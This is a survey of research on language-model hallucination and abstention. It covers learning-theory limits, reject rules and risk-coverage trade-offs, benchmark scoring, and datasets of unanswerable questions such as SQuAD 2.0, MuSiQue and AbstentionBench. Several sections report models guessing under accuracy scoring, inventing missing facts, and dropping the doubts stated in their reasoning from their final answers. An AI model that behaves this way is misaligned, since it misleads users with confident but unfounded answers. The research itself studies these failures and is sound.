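An older branch of learning theory studies what anyone could learn from true statements alone, given unlimited time and computing power. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) traces it to work by Gold in 1967. A "language" in this theory is a set of strings, which can stand for all the true statements about some subject. The learner has a list of candidate languages and sees the strings of the correct one in some order, with every string eventually appearing. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the correct language.

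In a hypothetical endless row of numbered buildings, either every building charges a pet deposit or all but one do. The learner sees only statements of the form "Building n charges a deposit," and an adversary chooses their order.

The adversary starts by holding back building 1. If building 1 were the exception, the learner would eventually have to conclude that it was. As soon as the learner does, the adversary names building 1 and holds back the lowest-numbered building not yet named, until the learner concludes that this one is the exception. The adversary then names it too, and continues in the same way. Every building is eventually named, so they all charge a deposit, but the learner has been wrong infinitely many times. It can never tell whether a building is missing from the list because it charges no deposit or because the adversary has not named it yet.

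Gold and later Angluin showed that most interesting collections of languages have this problem. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Angluin also proved that the problem remains when the examples are random, so it does not depend on an adversary choosing them.

Producing true statements is easier than identifying all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of candidate languages, some method will eventually produce only new, true statements. In the row of buildings, a model could name any building as charging a deposit except the lowest-numbered one it has not seen. If one building charges no deposit, the model will eventually leave out exactly that one, but if they all charge deposits, it will always leave out a building that it could truthfully have named.

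Kalavasis and colleagues show that avoiding hallucination can require giving up breadth, which they define as the ability to produce every true statement the model has not yet seen. A model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has no breadth. They prove that if a learner cannot identify the languages in a collection from true statements, no model that writes one word at a time can achieve full breadth and also stop hallucinating.

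The trade-off is milder if a model doesn't need full breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a later method that eventually makes no errors and still produces at least half of the true statements, measured as a long-run share. No method can guarantee more, because the training examples may already include the other half. They also consider collections too large to list, some of which are learnable only if the model may keep making errors forever, though its error rate can approach zero.

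### What negative examples add

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a separate program trained to detect hallucinations faces the same obstacle if it is trained only on true statements. The detector can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and it must eventually decide whether the model produces any false ones. It can do this for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify.

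Identifying the language makes detection easy, because the detector can compare the model's statements with the true ones. Karbasi and colleagues also show the reverse, that a detector can be used to identify the language. They treat each candidate language as a model's output and discard any candidate that lacks a statement they have already seen. The detector then rules out candidates that contain false statements, such as "every building charges a deposit" when one building does not. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both checks is the right one.

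If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, it can report a hallucination as soon as it finds one of them among the model's outputs. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every list of candidate languages, provided that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such negative examples also allow a model to stop hallucinating while keeping full breadth.

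A negative example is different from a statement of ignorance, as these four training examples show:

| Training example | What it settles |
|---|---|
| "Building 17 charges $300" | The deposit is $300 |
| "Building 17 charges $300", labelled false | The deposit is not $300, but it could be another amount or none |
| "The lease for building 17 sets no deposit" | The lease sets no deposit of any amount |
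| "I don't know what building 17 charges" | Nothing about the deposit |

In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, a question that has received only abstentions is treated as if it had never appeared. Statements of ignorance can show a model how and when people abstain, but they don't rule out any answers. A statement that a lease sets no deposit, however, rules out every amount, so it gives the model the same information as many negative examples. Adding absence cases to training data can therefore supply facts or examples of behaviour, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same effect from both.

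Negative examples can be an inefficient way to teach arbitrary facts. Learning that someone was not born on 3 July still leaves 364 possible dates, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector would need. Reinforcement learning supplies some negative examples by giving low scores to the model's wrong answers. But a low score for inventing the deposit on one lease does not teach the model the deposit on the next, so the model would have to learn more generally when to abstain. The theorems do not show that it will, because they assume that every false statement eventually appears labeled as false.

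## When to answer and when to abstain: selective prediction

Whether an uncertain model should give its best guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Decades ago, engineers worked out how to combine these two factors for machines that read printed characters.

### The reject rule

Chow published the standard rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine computes the probability of every possible answer and gives the most probable one, unless that probability falls below a fixed threshold, in which case it abstains, or "rejects" the input. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs.

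The threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L. If the best answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores on average

p − L(1 − p)

This is better than the zero for abstaining when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when

p > L/(1 + L)

For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the decision changes with L:

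| Cost of an error (L) | Answer if p exceeds | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The right L depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry.

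The rule also depends on the probabilities being correct. When they are only estimates, separate thresholds for different kinds of answer can work better than a single one. If a model is overconfident when it quotes a deposit, but not when it reports that a clause is missing, the threshold for quoting a deposit should be higher.

### Risk and coverage

People often can't assign a value to L, but they may know what error rate they could accept. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the cost-based approach with one that maximises coverage (the share of questions the model answers) while keeping risk (the error rate among those answers) within a set limit.

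*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage and risk for a pair of functions, f and g. The function f produces an answer to each input x, and g(x) is the probability of giving that answer rather than abstaining. Coverage is the average of g(x). Risk is the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

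These ten made-up answers are ordered from most to least confident. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the model gives that answer and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 94% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 91% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 85% | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 17% |
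| 70% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 45% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a risk-coverage curve. A user who accepts a risk of 15% can get seven answers, and one who accepts no errors can get four. If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, risk would stay near 30% at every level of coverage.

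With L = 3, the model should give only the six answers above 75% confidence, which score 5 − 3 = 2. Giving all ten would score 7 − 9 = −2, which is lower than the 0 it would score by abstaining on every question.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask how many questions a learner can answer if it must never be wrong. Their method keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all those rules agree. Suppose landlords in a city charge pet deposits only in buildings above a certain height. A learner has seen a three-storey building without a deposit and an eight-storey building with one. It can safely answer for two storeys or ten, but it must abstain on five, because the cut-off could lie on either side. More examples narrow the range of heights on which it must abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for a finite list of possible rules, the share of questions the learner must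 decline shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many possible rules, it may have to decline every question.

This method assumes that one of the rules is exactly right, and it helps little with arbitrary facts. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, all 365 dates fit the data, so the learner has to abstain. When questions come from the same source as the training data, the share it abstains on is roughly equal to the singleton share, which is also approximately the lowest hallucination rate a calibrated model can have.

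Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a more practical method for neural networks that are already trained. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and the network abstains often enough to stay within it with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as an error if the correct label was not among the network's top five guesses.

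Test results can support such a guarantee. If a model's risk were 2% or more, its chance of giving 342 correct answers in a row would be at most 0.98³⁴², or 0.1%. A developer who fixes the threshold in advance and then sees 342 correct answers in a row on fresh test questions can therefore claim with 99.9% confidence that the risk is below 2%. The claim covers only future questions from the same source as the test questions.

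### How the share of absence cases shifts the decision

The probability that an answer is right depends partly on the model's prior probability that information is absent, which it learns from its training data.

Suppose a model reads a long, complete lease and finds no pet clause. The model never finds a clause that isn't there, but it misses an existing one a quarter of the time. Finding nothing is therefore four times as likely when the clause is absent as when it is present, so by Bayes' rule the model should multiply its prior odds of absence by 4. If 5% of its training cases lacked an answer, the odds go from 5:95 to 20:95, a 17% probability of absence. If 40% did, they go from 40:60 to 160:60, or 73%.

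Suppose every pet clause the model has seen sets a deposit of $300. If the penalty for an error is L = 3, the model needs more than 75% confidence to answer.

| Absence cases in training | Belief that the clause is absent | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | "$300" |
| 20% | 50% | Abstain |
| 40% | 73% | Abstain |
| 70% | 90% | "Not in this document" |

In the first row, the model has looked for the clause and not found it, but still makes up a deposit. This is the rational choice given its training data. If the information is absent in 40% of cases, but in only 5% of cases in the training text because people rarely record absence (a missing-not-at-random, or MNAR, mechanism), the model will confabulate even though it reasons correctly.

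A developer who knows how often the information is absent in training and in use can correct the model's estimated probability of absence without retraining. If the share of absence cases is 5% in training and 40% in use, the correction multiplies the odds of absence by about 12.7, which raises an estimate of 17% to 73%. This works if the training data contain some absence cases and the model overlooks clauses equally often in training and in use.

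Changing the share, however, raises or lowers the model's belief in absence for every lease without changing their order from most to least likely to lack the clause. Raising the share alone therefore reduces invented deposits but increases abstentions and false reports of absence. To reduce all three, the model has to read more accurately. If it overlooked only one clause in twenty, finding nothing would favour absence 20 to 1, and its belief in absence would be 51% with a 5% share and 93% with a 40% share. Absence cases could both change what the model expects and give it practice at checking. The first hypothesis, that adding them reduces confabulation without making the model decline questions it can answer, holds only if that practice makes the model read more accurately.

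### Why accuracy makes guessing the best policy

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A mistake and an "I don't know" both score zero, so L is 0 and the threshold is 0%. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the plausible answers, because at least one of them has some chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average.

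Adding absence cases to a test does not remove this incentive. A model can then earn credit for answering "it is not there", but when it is uncertain whether the clause is missing, it still scores higher by guessing that the clause is present or absent than by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's grading guide, "I don't know" could still score lower (3 or 4 points out of 10) than a fair response containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

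On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

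### Stating the penalty in the question

If the penalty for errors were hidden, the model would have no basis for deciding how cautious to be, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. The rule can describe a penalty of L for errors or, equivalently, partial credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. With L = 3, the partial-credit version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Under both versions, answering is then worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

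They tested the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the released code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but gives the same total cost, so it is unclear which version they ran.) Each model answered the plain questions and then the same questions with L stated as 0, 1, 3 or 9. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree.

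| Model | Plain question: right / wrong | With check: right / wrong | Score at L = 1, penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

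On plain questions, the check cut errors by a third or more, but it also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because, when its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining.

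Stating the penalty also changed how the models behaved without the check. Kalai and colleagues found that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. When told that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained less, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

However, the models abstained far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model that estimated its chances well could get the same score if it failed to apply the stated threshold.

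A model that follows a stated penalty in this test might still guess in ordinary use, because users rarely state one. SimpleQA questions also have known answers, so the results concern gaps in a model's knowledge, not whether it can notice a missing clause.

### Abstentions as missing data

Selective prediction scores a model on the answers it gives, but measuring over-abstention requires knowing what the model would have said when it abstained. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats those withheld answers as missing data in Rubin's sense, and defines a model's counterfactual score as its average score if it had not been allowed to abstain.

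In their example, a classifier faces 100 inputs, half of which we can call easy and half hard. It gets all the easy ones right. It would get 80% of the hard ones right, but it abstains on 40 of them and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Its accuracy on the inputs it answers is 58 out of 60, or 97%. To estimate the counterfactual score, an evaluator can count each hard answer five times, because 10 answers represent 50 inputs, which gives 50 + 5 × 8 = 90 correct out of 100. A second classifier abstains just as often but would get only 60% of the hard inputs right. It scores 93% on what it answers and 80% counterfactually, so the two classifiers differ by about 3 points on answered inputs but by 10 points counterfactually.

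Choe and colleagues show that the available data determine the counterfactual score under two conditions:

- **Missing at random:** for any given input, whether the model abstains must be unrelated to whether its answer would have been right. This holds if the test data are independent of the training data, since the model sees the input but not the correct answer. It can fail if the test questions leaked into training.
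- **Positivity:** the model must have at least some small chance of answering every input.

A model that always abstains on certain inputs breaks the second condition. If the first classifier never answered a hard input, the evaluator would see 50 correct answers out of 50, and the counterfactual score could be anything from 50% to 100%. More test data would not narrow the range. A fixed threshold like Chow's has this effect, because a model with the same confidence in the same input always makes the same decision. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to supply a version that answers every input with at least an agreed minimum probability.

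Their own estimation method combines weighting, as in the example, with a prediction of how well the model would score on each input. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers about 5% of the time, as they should, and were about half as wide as those from weighting alone.

With a language model, an evaluator can often just ask for a guess. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors would not be penalized, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions, but its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the additional questions it answered right, so most of its original abstentions were not over-abstention. This method assumes that the instruction to guess doesn't also change what the model answers.

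### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on short factual questions, using the open model Qwen3-14B. They set a confidence threshold τ and scored a correct answer 1 − τ, an error −τ and an abstention 0. This is the earlier scoring rule rescaled, with τ = L/(1 + L).

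The first approach used reinforcement learning, with four versions of the training procedure, each run three times. In the second, the unchanged model wrote a candidate answer, and the system showed it only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded τ. A basic filter estimated this chance by asking the original model whether the candidate was true, then adjusting the model's confidence to match its results on 500 other questions. A learned selector was a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 candidate answers marked right or wrong.

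The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The selector and its calibration used only TriviaQA questions, so NQ-Open tests whether they work on a different dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
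| Basic filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the basic filter and made fewer errors. The gain in coverage came almost entirely from the stricter threshold, where the basic filter answered only 2 of 2,000 questions and the selector answered about 21%. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40%, but the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the basic filter.

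All the reinforcement-learning versions abstained far more than the original model, but the differences between versions varied from run to run, and none of the changes Terven and colleagues tested brought a reliable improvement. They identify one difficulty with the method, which scores each response relative to others for the same question. If all the sampled responses are answers, raising τ lowers every score by the same amount, so the relative scores don't reflect the larger penalty for errors. Reinforcement learning also used fewer training questions than the selector (504 versus 2,000), but far more computing time.

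On NQ-Open, even the selector did worse than always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it let through were right. Some of the shortfall came from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. In a review of 150 responses from both collections, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting them brought the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

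The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the basic filter did on NQ-Open, so its main failure was that its probabilities were poorly calibrated for a new collection. A developer could recalibrate it with labelled questions from the new source. To cover missing information, those questions would have to include some whose requested information is absent, which neither collection was designed to include.

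## Datasets of unanswerable questions

TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain only questions that have answers, so they cannot test whether a model notices that information is missing. To test this, researchers write questions that a passage does not answer, delete something an answer depends on, collect questions nobody can answer, or keep real searches that turned up nothing.

### Writing questions that a passage does not answer

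Every question in the first version of SQuAD, Stanford's collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, could be answered from its paragraph. A model could therefore do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it was an answer. To prevent this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to create SQuAD 2.0.

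Paid workers read each paragraph and wrote up to five questions that it could not answer. The questions had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain a believable wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, so a model could wrongly answer with the name of the act. Asking for the pet deposit in a lease that sets only a parking deposit would test the same skill.

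Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Only abstaining earned credit on an unanswerable question. The best of three systems scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because nearly half the test questions had no answer. Roughly half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the wrong answers that had been planted.

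Systems on the public SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard passed the human score in 2019, and the dataset now serves mainly as one part of larger tests. Some of its labels are also wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer.

### Deleting something the answer depends on

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built questions that take two to four steps to answer. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a model must find that the first president was Sam Nujoma, and then find who followed him. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. To make an unanswerable version of a question, the researchers picked one step at random and made sure that its answer appeared in none of the paragraphs.

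The dataset contains about 50,000 questions in pairs with identical wording. A model gets no credit for a pair unless it correctly judges which of the two has enough information, so it can't succeed by relying on the wording alone. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with 45 of the labels.

A cruder method deletes everything in a problem except the question. Kirichenko and colleagues did this to mathematics and science problems, leaving questions about quantities the text never gives. Other researchers generate arithmetic problems by computer and remove one necessary fact from each.

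Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, made much smaller deletions. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each of which gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations and then asks the solver to translate new ones. Their Question Damage Score measures what a puzzle loses if one example disappears:

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need at least one word found in example j and in no other example

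A question is treated as needing a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so deleting that example damages both. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 have at least one example whose deletion would damage a question.

Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of each puzzle, one with its highest-scoring example removed and one with a randomly chosen example removed. They told three models to write "N/A" for any question that the remaining examples could not answer.

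| Model | Altered puzzles with an abstention (of 106) | Of these, puzzles where the model had answered the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Of Claude's 21 abstentions, the most of any model, 10 followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones, so Claude abstained about as often when the deletion did more damage. These counts are coarse because they cover whole puzzles, and a deletion usually damages only a minority of a puzzle's questions.

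The models also answered some questions correctly after the information they supposedly needed was deleted. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion that it had itself judged to make the puzzle unsolvable. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%. Gemini may have seen the published puzzles during training, or inferred the missing word from related ones, which can remain in the puzzle because the damage score treats "walk" and "walked" as unrelated. Each model also tried each version only once, so some of the gains could be chance. Even so, deleting information from a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the answer.

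### Collecting questions that nobody can answer

The SelfAware dataset relies on the fact that a model can't have memorised the answer to a question that has none. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), its builders took 2,858 apparently unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three reviewers all judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions from existing collections, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

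*Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) introduced a similar dataset, Known Unknown Questions (KUQ), which includes questions about future events, unsolved problems and matters of controversy. A question labeled unanswerable can become answerable once the event happens or someone solves the problem.

These datasets test whether a model recognises the limits of human knowledge. A model can do this without searching a document, so a high score is weak evidence that it would notice that a clause is missing from a lease.

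### Keeping real searches

Natural Questions consists of searches that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia page. Annotators marked the answer if they found one, and the dataset includes many searches for which they found none. Nobody wrote these questions to trick a model, but an answer can be missing for several reasons.

*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) classified 800 unanswerable examples from Natural Questions and the multilingual TyDi QA. Some had answers elsewhere on the web, but the search had supplied the wrong page. Others were too vague to interpret or rested on a false premise. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) sampled 100 examples from Natural Questions and found that 20 were not questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour".

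A single "no answer" label hides these differences. A model trained on it may learn to say that information doesn't exist when the search merely failed to find it.

Questions labeled answerable can also turn out to be unanswerable. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators rechecked questions that already had a "yes" or "no" answer, and marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from BoolQ-X as unanswerable. One question was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage didn't mention Australia. The original annotator may have taken the missing information to mean "no".

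### Shortcuts

A model can sometimes recognize a computer-generated unanswerable question without checking whether the text contains an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested this by replacing the human-written unanswerable questions with two computer-generated kinds. One kind paired a real question with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other used rules to swap words in a question. They trained and tested the same systems on each version of the dataset. The best score was 83.0 with mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with swapped words, but 67.6 with the human-written questions.

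Automatically generated unanswerable questions often lack a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. If a question asks for a company and the paragraph names none, a model can abstain without understanding the question or the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues discuss an earlier dataset in which 65% of the unanswerable examples had this flaw.

Matched pairs make such shortcuts much less useful. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model that could read only one paragraph, although every question requires at least two. It scored 35.7 on the answerable questions but only 2.3 on the pairs, while their best model without this restriction fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The scoring for pairs is stricter for every model, but the restricted model lost over 90% of its score, compared with about a third for the other.

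Each way of making absence cases leaves its own possible clues:

| Dataset | Why the answer is missing | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A worker wrote a question the paragraph doesn't answer | A changed name or date, or an added "never" |
| MuSiQue | The paragraphs lack one step | None in the wording, which is identical in both twins |
| Problems without their background | Only the final question remains | A very short prompt that mentions things it never introduced |
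| SelfAware and KUQ | Nobody knows, or people disagree | The topic, such as the future |
| Natural Questions | Annotators found no answer on the page | A vague or garbled search |

A model that relies on one of these clues will miss cases where information is absent but the clue doesn't appear. For example, it might learn from SQuAD 2.0 to reject questions with a changed date, but still invent an amount when a tenant asks about the deposit and forgets to attach the lease. Developers should therefore train the model on several kinds of missing information and test it on a kind that wasn't in its training data.

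### How popular question sets lost their absence cases

Many well-known datasets originally included unanswerable questions, which their builders removed. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) describes how Natural Questions became NQ-Open. The researchers kept only questions with a short answer, dropped those with answers longer than five tokens, and discarded the Wikipedia pages. This left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing, all with answers.

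TriviaQA pairs each question with documents found through search. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, some of the documents found did not contain the answer, and the final dataset leaves those out. For NewsQA, workers wrote questions after reading only a summary of a news article, so some questions asked for things the article never mentioned. These made up 9.5% of the questions and were also removed. SimpleQA also contains only questions with known answers.

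Keeping only questions with short, known answers makes grading easy. But it is also an extreme case of data missing not at random (MNAR), since questions are removed because their answer is "none".

Even in a dataset of answerable questions, the passages supplied with a question may not contain its answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that this was true of more than half the examples they checked from MuSiQue's answerable version and from HotpotQA, another collection of multi-step questions.

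They then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 HotpotQA examples. In one version of the training data, every example kept its original answer. In another, they changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples whose passages were insufficient to answer the question.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| All original answers | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
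| 400 answers changed to "I don't know" | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Training only on answers eliminated abstention, and the 400 absence cases restored little of it. One possible reason is that roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples had insufficient passages, so about 700 still taught the model to answer without enough information. The training was also unstable, with large differences between saved versions of the model, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Abstention on MuSiQue followed the same pattern.

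### When retrieved passages are not enough

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and pass the passages they find to the model. Joren and colleagues call these passages sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. If another passage says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two together are sufficient. Using this definition, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

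Supplying passages made models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. The better test is what happens when they don't, as in 52 of the examples with human labels:

| Model, given insufficient passages | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
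|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

When the passages were sufficient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered incorrectly 3.2% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.3%. Both models made many more errors when the passages were related but incomplete.

On the larger datasets, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. They had memorized some answers and could guess others, particularly to yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against always abstaining when passages are insufficient. Combining a sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 2 to 10 percentage points in the best cases. Memorized information is much less useful for questions about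 a private document such as a lease, so abstaining whenever the document is insufficient would lose few correct answers.

### AbstentionBench

By 2025 there were dozens of abstention datasets, with different definitions and scoring methods. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 candidates and combined the most suitable with their own altered mathematics and science problems to create AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The benchmark includes SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded SelfAware because its questions are not labelled by type, and a version of Natural Questions because models could answer many of its "unanswerable" searches without the page.

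The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, several sizes of Llama and the Tülu 3 series. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. These are averages across the datasets:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
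| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Llama's average recall barely changed with a fifty-fold increase in size. Recall varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient.

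Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. In the two pairs of models that differed only in this training, it raised accuracy slightly and cut recall by 24 percentage points on average. The models often made up the missing facts, even in mathematics. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

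The test itself could have caused part of this drop. Kirichenko and colleagues ended the reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer", which may have encouraged the models to give one. OpenAI's o1, which reasons without that prompt, had nearly the same recall as GPT-4o, although the two models are not a matched pair.

The automatic grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human judgments 88% of the time on whether a response was an abstention. But its instructions also included whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its decisions. Adding an instruction that described when to abstain improved recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, so the models were able to abstain in at least some of the cases where they had failed to.

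### Results on newer models

Later tests also find that reasoning training hurts abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which pairs 6,069 images with instructions for a robot, GPT-5.4 abstained less when it used more reasoning effort. Its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, abstained about as often as the full model.

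Small open models still have trouble with the older datasets. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were more likely to begin an answer or an abstention. The models were more likely to begin an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

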